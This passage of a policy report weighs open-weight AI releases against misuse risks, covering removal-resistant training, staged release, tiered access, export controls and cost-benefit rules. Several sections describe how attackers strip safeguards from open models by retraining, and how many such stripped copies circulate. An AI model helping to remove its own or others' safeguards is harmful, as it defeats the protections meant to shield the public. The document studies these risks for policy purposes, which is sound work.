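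A developer also has to choose its filter before pre-training, when it knows least about the finished model. If the filter misses something, the developer may have to train the model again to fix the problem fully.

### Training meant to resist removal

Adding safeguards after pre-training is much cheaper, and researchers have tried many ways to make these safeguards harder to remove. Some methods scramble the model's internal representation of a dangerous subject. Others simulate an attacker's retraining during safeguard training, so that the model learns to withstand it.

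The 2026 evidence on methods for making models resist harmful retraining is discouraging. In a March survey, Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last for several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute similarly judges that an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues called one such method promising but early-stage.

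The survey and the institute both prefer data filtering, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute helped run *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien and Casper worked on both that study and the survey. There is broader evidence that removal-resistant training performs poorly, since many separate teams have broken these defences.

Making safeguards much harder to remove might still not help against most users, who can download a version that someone else has already stripped of them. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 such versions on Hugging Face. Suppose a new method raised the cost of removal from $100 to $100,000. If 10,000 people downloaded the stripped version, the cost would be $10 each. The higher cost would still deter an attacker who wanted a skill that nobody else had any reason to restore and share.

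### Two staged releases

Staged release gives people time to adapt without changing what the model can do. Z.ai and Anthropic used it in 2026 for models that were good at attacking software, but in very different ways.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which it limited the model's most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia has worked with Z.ai on a risk framework, so he was not independent of the company.

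The weights came out on 28 August by most accounts, although noze gives 25 August. The identifier of the model's Hugging Face page contains a creation time of 25 August, so Z.ai probably set up the page three days before making the files public.

Cornelißen observes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai said it would use them to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. But better refusals offer little protection once people can retrain the model, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the weights. Repairs to other people's software would have lasted longer than better refusals. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, but it did so on the day it announced GLM-5.3, so it had found those flaws before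 the delay began.

Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights of Mythos Preview. It reported that selected defenders with access to the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That is about four times Z.ai's figure, but the totals are not directly comparable because they depend on how many people searched, how long they searched and what they counted as a flaw. Both companies also had a commercial reason to advertise a large number. Users remain exposed to flaws that have been found but not repaired.

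The restriction disadvantaged everyone outside the selected group, because they could not use the same model to search their own software before GLM-5.3 arrived.

### How long a delay has to be

A delay protects users only if they install a patch before the delay ends. Somebody first has to find the flaw, and the software's maintainers have to write the patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. Installation is slow too. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, examined flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of them, and that 8% were still open after a year.

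If half of the remaining flaws are fixed every 55 days, the share fixed by the end of a delay is roughly:

share fixed = 1 − 2^(−(d − w) ÷ 55)

Here d is the delay in days and w is the time it takes to find the flaw and write the patch. If w is longer than d, the share is zero.

| Delay | Patch ready at the start | Patch takes 30 days | Patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16% | 0% | 0% |
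| 2 months | 53% | 31% | 0% |
| 4 months | 78% | 68% | 31% |
| 6 months | 90% | 85% | 68% |

These numbers are only a guide. Verizon found that organisations did little patching in the first month, so 16% is probably too high for two weeks. The formula also leaves only 1% of flaws open after a year, not 8%. AI could help people write and install patches faster. But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who has not installed it.

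Two weeks is therefore too short for most repairs, unless the developer has been sharing its findings with maintainers for months beforehand. Four months is long enough to help with flaws that maintainers repair quickly. About four months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic could decide who used its own model, but not the length of this head start, which depended on how soon another developer caught up.

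A developer can use the same calculation to decide how long to delay a release. It could wait until maintainers had patched the serious flaws its model had found and a set share of users had installed the patches, rather than announce a date in advance. Maintainers who never respond could hold up the release indefinitely, so the developer would also need a final deadline.

### Tiered access

A staged release normally ends with everyone having the model. Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels policy organisation, propose a system in which some models might never reach that point. Under their proposal, a developer grants as much openness as it can show to be safe:

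- Most models remain open to everyone.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers can download it.
- Other researchers can work with such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them run experiments without getting the weights.
- Some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

They give no numerical threshold for moving a model from one tier to another. They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and they suggest that developers make a "safety case", a structured argument that uses evidence to support precise claims about a model's safety. Some institutes could also work with intelligence agencies to take classified information about threats into account when setting the thresholds.

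The evidence in the earlier sections suggests that a worst-case test would count against open release if it showed the model giving novices substantial help with a weapon. A developer could release a model more openly if equally dangerous weights were already public, or if defenders had made the repairs that delaying release was meant to allow. The developer could not reverse that decision once the weights were public.

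For downloads, Özcan and colleagues point to medical research archives such as dbGaP, which holds genetic data. A committee at the US National Institutes of Health reviews each request for access, and the researcher's institution takes responsibility for how the data is used. This settles who verifies users, but it favours people at established institutions. An independent security researcher, or a scientist at a university the reviewers don't know, might struggle to qualify.

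Weights are also less forgiving of a leak than most research data, because one copy is enough to give everyone the model. If each of n approved users has an independent chance q of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 500 approved users independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking a model's weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. With 20 users, it is about 4%. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum within about a week.

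A sandbox avoids that risk because the weights stay with the developer. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called split deployment, in which users hold part of the model and the developer runs the rest. It is slower because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model the developer would have to keep.

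Under any voluntary system of tiers, one developer can also place its model in a restricted tier while another publishes a model that is just as capable. This weakness ended Anthropic's head start.

### Which measures help against which harms

Defenders can do little to prepare for abuse imagery, unlike the other two harms. They can't patch anything, so delaying a release only postpones the abuse. Casper explains in his talk that people who make these images favour open models because they can run them on their own devices, where nobody monitors the output. A company that runs an image model as a service can check each request and picture.

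Data filtering has a mixed record with images. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of its open model Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company loosened it in the next version a few weeks later after users complained. An image model trained without sexual content is less useful to abusers, but they can add the missing ability by fine-tuning it.

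The table applies these findings to all three harms. Its ratings are judgments, and those for biology are the least certain because no trial has shown how much any of these measures reduces a novice's chance of success.

| Measure | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | No real help | Little, since they bind only law-abiding companies | Little, though they may give a platform grounds to remove a model |
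| Filters supplied with the weights | Against casual users only | Against casual users only | Against casual users only |
| Training that resists removal | Little so far | Little so far | Little so far |
| Leaving material out of pre-training | Helps with language models until someone supplies the information; weaker for DNA models | Little, because defenders need the same knowledge | Helps until someone fine-tunes the model |
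| Staged release | Little, unless the delay lasts for years | Helps if it lasts for months and defenders have access | Little |
| Downloads for verified users | Helps until a copy leaks | Helps until a copy leaks | Helps until a copy leaks |
| Monitored service with tiers | Helps against novices, less against trained scientists | Helps partly, because attackers and defenders make similar requests | Helps, because the provider can check every image |
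| Access for selected partners only | Helps until a rival publishes an equivalent | Helps until a rival publishes an equivalent, and lets partners make repairs | Helps, but abusers can keep using older open models |

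## Choosing rules for release and distribution

A developer's decision about release binds only that developer, so a careful decision protects people only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. A government can bind everyone in its territory, including the sites that distribute weights, the companies that run models and the people who use them. It has much less power over people abroad, who can copy published weights just as easily.

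### Four points where a government can intervene

| Point of intervention | Reach | Cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | Everyone who would later have used the weights | Testing and delay; harmless users lose the model if the government refuses | Foreign developers, stolen weights, models below the legal threshold |
| Sites that host weights | People who look for models in the usual places | Checking a huge number of uploads; wrongful removals | Private copies, file-sharing networks, foreign sites |
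| Firms that run models or build on them | Businesses, and anyone who rents computing power from them | Higher prices, less choice, legal work | People with their own hardware or a foreign supplier |
| The person who does harm | Misuse of any tool, open or closed | Little for harmless users; police and courts need money and skill | Anonymous and foreign offenders, and people who don't fear punishment |

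Only a rule for developers can keep a dangerous ability from spreading in the first place. It is also the least selective of the four, because anyone can get the weights once a developer publishes them.

Hosting sites can't test every model they carry. Hugging Face alone has more than two million, so requiring sites to remove reported models is more realistic than requiring them to examine each one. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media later found that users had moved over 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which matters most for harms that take no skill to cause.

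Firms that run models can see some misuse. The Russian group APT28, for instance, used an open-weight Qwen model through an online service that could have blocked its requests. Large models need servers that most people have to rent, so rules for cloud companies also affect some criminals. But most firms that build on open-weight models are ordinary businesses, which, as Amodei argued, are unlikely to misuse them.

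Punishing people who use a model to do harm leaves everyone else free to use it. Laws can also allow prosecution before the harm is complete. For example, a bill the British government introduced in 2025 would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. But punishment is a poor safeguard against someone using a model to start a pandemic, because it comes after the deaths and may not deter a person who wants to cause them.

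### American policy since 2024

The US government has considered restricting open weights several times but has not done so. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised that the evidence did not justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance which signs would show that the risk had become too great, and keep the ability to act on them.

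In January 2025 the Commerce Department created the first export control on model weights, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. The exemption never mattered in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration's chip rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the January 2025 rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

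The new administration at first favoured open weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on social media that a year earlier Washington had been "debating a ban on open weight models". Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) took the post as a sign that he opposed export controls on these models.

Chinese progress made that position harder to hold. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Another idea debated that summer was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A White House technology strategy followed in August. Its 24 pages list 15 critical areas of technology and never mention open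 weights, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

By late 2026 officials were discussing a milder plan, which would make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, describes the plan. It would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without a restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and the government had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models. Two House committee chairmen had opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

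Disclosure might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, which seems to be growing. Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A year earlier, closed models had accounted for about 80%. These shares exaggerate the change in the wider economy, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most businesses do. Disclosure would do nothing about misuse, because extortion gangs won't disclose which models they use.

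### Export controls on published weights

American export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, so a control on the weights themselves has to take effect before publication. Khawam argues that export controls can still work afterwards, "but only at the right chokepoints". A government could still control chips, access to models that run on a company's own servers, and business with the developer.

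Chip controls can slow the training of the next model but can hardly stop people from running one that is already public. A foreign data centre just under the November rule's limit could run more than 40 copies of GLM-5.2, at 16 chips per copy, for Chinese companies.

Controls on hosted access can work quickly because the developer still has the weights. The main example is the June order against Anthropic, which National Law Review describes as an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on powers over military-intelligence uses. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

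The legal basis for such an order is uncertain. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls govern the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders. When a foreign customer uses Claude, the weights stay in the United States and only the answers leave. It is unsettled whether that counts as an export. Publishing weights for anyone anywhere to download is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "export", but the regulations have traditionally not restricted published weights.

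Sanctions on a developer could stop American companies from paying it, using its online service or signing a commercial licence with it. That would hurt Moonshot, because companies need its agreement to host Kimi K3 for others. Sanctions would have less effect on the use of GLM-5.2, because its MIT licence requires no further dealings with Z.ai.

A government could also require a licence before a domestic developer publishes weights. An analysis in Just Security objects that the developer would then have to check who its users are, which would end open access, and that the control would do little about misuse at home. It recommends judging each model separately. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research organisation, argues that governments should drop export controls that don't achieve their aim and help defensive tools spread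 instead. Both objections have more force for a weak model than for one that could help a novice cause a pandemic, where the purpose of the control would be to end open access.

### Licences to publish and freedom of speech

A government that licenses the release of weights decides in advance what people may publish. American courts call this a prior restraint and are more suspicious of it than of punishment after publication.

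The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to put the source code of encryption programs on the internet. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision. Another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

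Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning extends to weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that it doesn't, because weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that courts should treat a language model as speech because it is built from human expression and models it. A restriction would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that it has a compelling reason and that the rule is narrowly drawn. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that some laws on weights could violate the First Amendment but many would not.

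Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most downloads, since people don't download a file of 700 billion numbers to learn what its author thinks. But some researchers do study weights, including those who found an internal pattern behind emergent misalignment. A scientist who publishes a model for others to examine has a better claim to be communicating something, and a court might protect that scientist without protecting a company that publishes weights as a product.

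Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof. Applied to weights, these rules would mean a deadline for testing, followed by release unless the government persuaded a judge to block it.

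The June order had none of these features. It restricted access to a service, so it didn't test the law on publishing weights. But it shows how an export power can operate without public criteria or a hearing. A deadline would also have a drawback. Testers could perhaps meet a short one, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about a month after the announcement. But courts might not let the government use the same process to hold a model back for the four months or more that defenders need for repairs.

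### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and it exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. All of them still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial agreements for particular uses. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would qualify, but the licences of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 probably would not, because both put extra conditions on some companies.

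The exemption does not cover models that present "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about twice the European threshold, so the strongest open-weight models are likely to approach or exceed it.

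Developers of such models have four further duties, and publishing the weights affects each of them differently:

- Testing the model, including with simulated attacks, is no harder for an open-weight model, and outsiders can repeat the tests.
- Assessing and reducing risks is possible before release. Afterwards the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.
- Reporting serious incidents depends on learning about them, and the developer can't see how people use their copies.
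- Protecting the model against theft has no purpose once anyone can download it.

Most people who retrain a published model do not have these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on a billion tokens takes about one five-thousandth of that threshold, and removing safeguards can take even less.

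The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced a fine or withdrawal order against an open-weight developer. A withdrawal order could remove a model from European websites and products, but not from private machines.

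### Openness and control in China

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing's rules affect the supply more than those of Washington or Brussels. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made four points on international AI development at a conference in Shanghai. In the first, he said countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he said they should ensure "security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

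Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the risks of publishing model weights against the benefits. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing them, so it evidently found the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. It also had reasons to like the releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and suit companies short of chips, because users run the models on their own hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since it already monitors the internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change it.

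On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the terms. Exporters could not send certain technologies abroad at all, including AI that writes malicious code, evades detection and is capable of attacking critical infrastructure. They would need a licence for the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

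| Condition | Models affected, according to ChinaTalk |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations of training compute | No Chinese model released by 20 October |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's ten best in certain respects | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking |

GLM-5.3 is strong at cyberattacks but has fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Only the vague third condition might cover a similar model, unless it was good enough at attacks to fall under the ban. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models serve mainly to protect intellectual property, which would explain why they are based on size and rank rather than danger.

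The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and publishing restricted technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces a Chinese question-and-answer text in which the ministry says exports under that licence could mostly go ahead as soon as the exporter reports them. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through an API or an app, but installing one on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer whose model crossed the limit for malicious code would apparently have no legal way to publish it.

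Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the controls were announced, although the controls are not yet final. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* repeats a state-media report from 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases. Registration did not delay them long, since they finished within a week of the announcement, but state media had reason to choose successful examples.

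Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether automatic licences will be mere paperwork or a new means of control. They could become either, because even a formality gives officials advance notice of each release, and they could later make approval less automatic without building a new system. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly concludes that Beijing is letting models flow while making clear that it can stop them.

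Some companies became more cautious within a month. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, Tencent changed Hy4, and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. They connect these steps with the draft and with other official signals, including new safety standards from China's economic planning agency. CrowdStrike had also reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence of government pressure than Moonshot's, because a company that sells access to a model can have commercial reasons to keep the weights.

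### When one country bans a release and another allows it

Suppose country A decides that a new model is too dangerous to publish, but country B lets a developer there publish it. Country A makes it illegal to host, sell or use the model.

| Activity | Effect of A's ban |
|---|---|
| Sites in A host the weights | Stops, so users have to find a foreign copy |
| Cloud companies in A run the model for customers | Stops, including for attackers who would have rented it there |
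| Businesses in A build products on it | Mostly stops |
| People in A download it from abroad and run it privately | Continues, with some legal risk |
| Attackers abroad use it against people in A | Continues |
| Security teams in A use it to find and repair flaws | Stops, unless the law exempts them |

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports a ban on open models that fail a safety review, because a review without consequences would be ineffective. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. His objection is largely right about a model published abroad. Suppose country A bans such a model, and 1,000 people would use it against targets in A. If 700 of them live abroad and the ban deters half of the other 300, it prevents 15% of the attempts. If 90% of A's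 businesses obey the ban, it also ends almost all business use of the model in A.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison may make the ban look worse than it is. Businesses lose only the difference between the banned model and their next-best choice, which can be small. For abuse imagery, far more of the offenders and victims may live in the same country, so a domestic ban could prevent a larger share of the harm.

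A also has some influence over developers abroad. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, so it could lose business if the United States closed that market. An anonymous developer with no business in A has no such reason to comply. Foreign developers can also respond by refusing to license their models in A. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withholds rights from companies based in the EU, which keeps law-abiding European firms from building on the models but doesn't stop anyone with a copy from running it.

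The ban achieves more if the developer is in A and nobody in B can yet match the model, because it then delays publication until a rival catches up. If that takes four months, patches take 30 days to write, and defenders have access to the model in the meantime, users might have installed about two-thirds of the patches by then, based on the earlier estimate.

The events of June 2026 came close to this case, although they concerned a closed model. The day after the United States ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Critics of American policy argue in Lawfare that events in those weeks disproved the idea that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Customers who had lost access to Claude could turn to a Chinese model that no American official could switch off. But GLM-5.2 was far weaker than Mythos 5 at building attacks, so the order kept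 the stronger ability away from some potential attackers for a time, though it also harmed everyone else who used Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The effect of a ban on open releases depends heavily on which country imposes it. If the United States alone banned them, Chinese companies would go on publishing the strongest open-weight models. If China alone did, users would have to rely on weaker American and European models until developers there caught up. A joint ban would delay new releases for longer, because developers in other countries are further behind. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would still be in circulation, and anyone could continue to improve them.

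## Weighing misuse against access

Whoever has the final say over a release, whether a company or a government, has to compare the harm it would add with the benefit it would add. The simplest rule puts both in dollars. B is the benefit that the release adds each year, H is the cost of a serious harm, and p is how much the release raises the yearly chance of that harm. Publish the model if:

B > p × H

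The break-even probability is therefore B/H. If the release raises the chance of harm by less than that, its benefits exceed its expected cost.

### Two worked examples

Suppose B is $25 billion a year, roughly what Nagle and Yue estimated customers could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models. The assumed costs of misuse are $10 trillion for a severe pandemic and $50 billion for a very damaging cyberattack.

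Pandemic: $25 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.25% a year

Cyberattack: $25 billion ÷ $50 billion = 50% a year

A release that raised the yearly chance of the pandemic by 0.25 percentage points would cancel out the whole benefit. For a $50 billion cyberattack, the increase would have to be 50 percentage points. Two people who put the cyberattack increase at 1 and 20 percentage points could therefore both favour release, but if they put the pandemic increase at 0.05 and 1 percentage points, one would favour release and the other would oppose it.

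When a model could cause both harms, their expected costs add up. If a release added 0.1% to the chance of the pandemic and 20% to the chance of the cyberattack, each increase would have an expected cost of $10 billion a year. Together they would use up $20 billion of the $25 billion.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a much higher estimate of the harm in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). He thinks open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year, on average, than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is 4 to 40 times the benefit assumed above.

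Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths depends on a small chance of a very large disaster. He thinks such models would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest has to come from the "somewhat more" and from pandemics worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many people with some competence would attempt an attack.

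### The benefit of a single model

The $25 billion a year is the possible saving from all open models together, so any single release is worth less. Actual savings in 2025 were about $1 billion or less, and a new model adds only the benefit of its improvement over existing ones. The table shows the break-even probability for smaller benefits and for a less costly pandemic.

| Added benefit per year | $50 billion cyberattack | $1 trillion pandemic | $10 trillion pandemic |
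|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 50% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $250 million | 0.5% | 0.025% | 0.0025% |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest. A release with a benefit of $250 million fails the test if it raises the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by more than one in 40,000. No existing trial could detect an effect that small.

The added risk of one model is usually smaller too, so B and p have to describe the same change.

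### What a six-month delay has to achieve

At $25 billion a year, delaying a release by six months costs $12.5 billion. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the $10 trillion pandemic by 0.125 percentage points in total:

$12.5 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.125%

Some of that reduction is automatic, because nobody can misuse weights they don't have. If the model would add 0.1% a year to the risk, six months without it avoids 0.05 percentage points. The remaining 0.075 points have to come from what people do with the time. Suppose they improve the screening of DNA orders, and this cuts the added risk from 0.1% to 0.08% a year for the next five years. That saves another 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 points, bringing the total to 0.15, which is more than the 0.125 needed to justify the delay.

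If nobody uses a delay to reduce the risk, it is worthwhile only when the release itself would fail the test. For a model that adds $25 billion a year, a six-month delay would have to lower the chance of the $50 billion cyberattack by 25 percentage points. A six-month delay to a model that adds $1 billion a year costs $500 million, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the pandemic by 0.005 percentage points.

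### The value of waiting to learn

The rule considers only publishing now or never publishing, but a developer can also wait, learn more and then decide. Waiting can be very valuable because nobody can undo a release.

Suppose a developer thinks its model is 90% likely to be safe and 10% likely to be dangerous. Publishing it would bring a net benefit of $25 billion a year if it is safe and a net loss of $100 billion a year if it is dangerous. On average, publishing gains 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = $12.5 billion a year, so the rule favours release. Suppose also that the model will be obsolete in four years, and that six months of testing would show for certain whether it is dangerous.

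| Choice | Average net benefit over four years |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 4 × 12.5 = $50 billion |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, publish | 3.5 × 12.5 = $43.75 billion |
| Wait six months, publish only if safe | 0.9 × 25 × 3.5 = $78.75 billion |
| Publish now, withdraw after six months if dangerous | 6.25 + 78.75 = $85 billion |

Waiting is worth almost $29 billion more than publishing immediately, even though the release passes the simple test. The best choice is to publish and withdraw the model if necessary, but only the developer of a closed model can do that. With these numbers, waiting makes sense even if the tests have only an 18% chance of settling the question.

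Delaying a release is worth much less if a competitor is about to publish an equivalent model, because people could misuse that one instead. Delay can itself cause irreversible harm, such as when a hospital permanently loses its records in an attack that the withheld model would have prevented.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them. The savings go mainly to businesses that buy AI services, while a pandemic would kill people who have never used a model, many of them in poor countries. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but no company could pay for a $10 trillion pandemic, so the threat of lawsuits can't make a developer take the full cost into account. A developer weighing its own gains and losses will therefore favour release more often than society would.

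Other people's savings can't offset some harms. Few would accept that cheaper software for many businesses makes up for the sexual abuse imagery people make with open models. Defenders of openness can also appeal to rights, since a restriction limits what people who have harmed nobody may publish and use.

The risk of concentrated power is even harder to value in dollars. Someone who believed that keeping the best models closed added 0.1% a year to the chance of a lasting tyranny, and put the harm at $10 trillion, would add $10 billion a year to the benefits of open release. Another person could reject both numbers, and no evidence would settle their disagreement.

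The probability of a pandemic is hardly better known. Even the middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's answers runs from 0.005% to 1%, which includes the break-even figure of 0.25%. Those answers also cover the total risk of a human-caused outbreak, not the part that one release would add. So the rule can't settle the decision, but it does show which disagreements matter, and under it anyone who favours release has to say how small they think p is.

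### Ten careful developers

Even developers who weigh a release carefully can make the wrong decision together, because each decides separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the problem. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. All ten want only the common good, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. The chance that at least one publishes is:

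1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

When several developers can each release a model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, because anyone can download the model once it is released. If about ten developers judge independently, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time to bring the chance of a mistaken release down to 10%. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item at auction tends to win it and pay too much.

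Real developers don't make independent mistakes, since they run similar tests and read the same research. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of a mistaken release would fall back to 10%, but whenever one developer made the mistake, all ten would. The calculation also assumes that developers are altruistic, and those with a commercial reason to publish will wrongly favor release more often.

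Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their evidence before deciding and treat other developers' restraint as evidence. A developer whose tests look clean would then ask why nine competitors with equally capable models have held back. In one version of the model, four decision-makers do best if each acts only when its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Developers can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. American biologists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. A conference agreed on guidelines the following year.

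National law only moves the problem to the level of countries, because the country most optimistic about a release is the most likely to allow it. Vetoes create the opposite bias, toward blocking beneficial releases. If five agencies each had to approve such a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it.

The main objection is that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most of those with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies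 were often so deferential that they needed more dissent. History is less reassuring about knowledge that helps people build weapons. Bostrom and colleagues mention *The Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published it, and they think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

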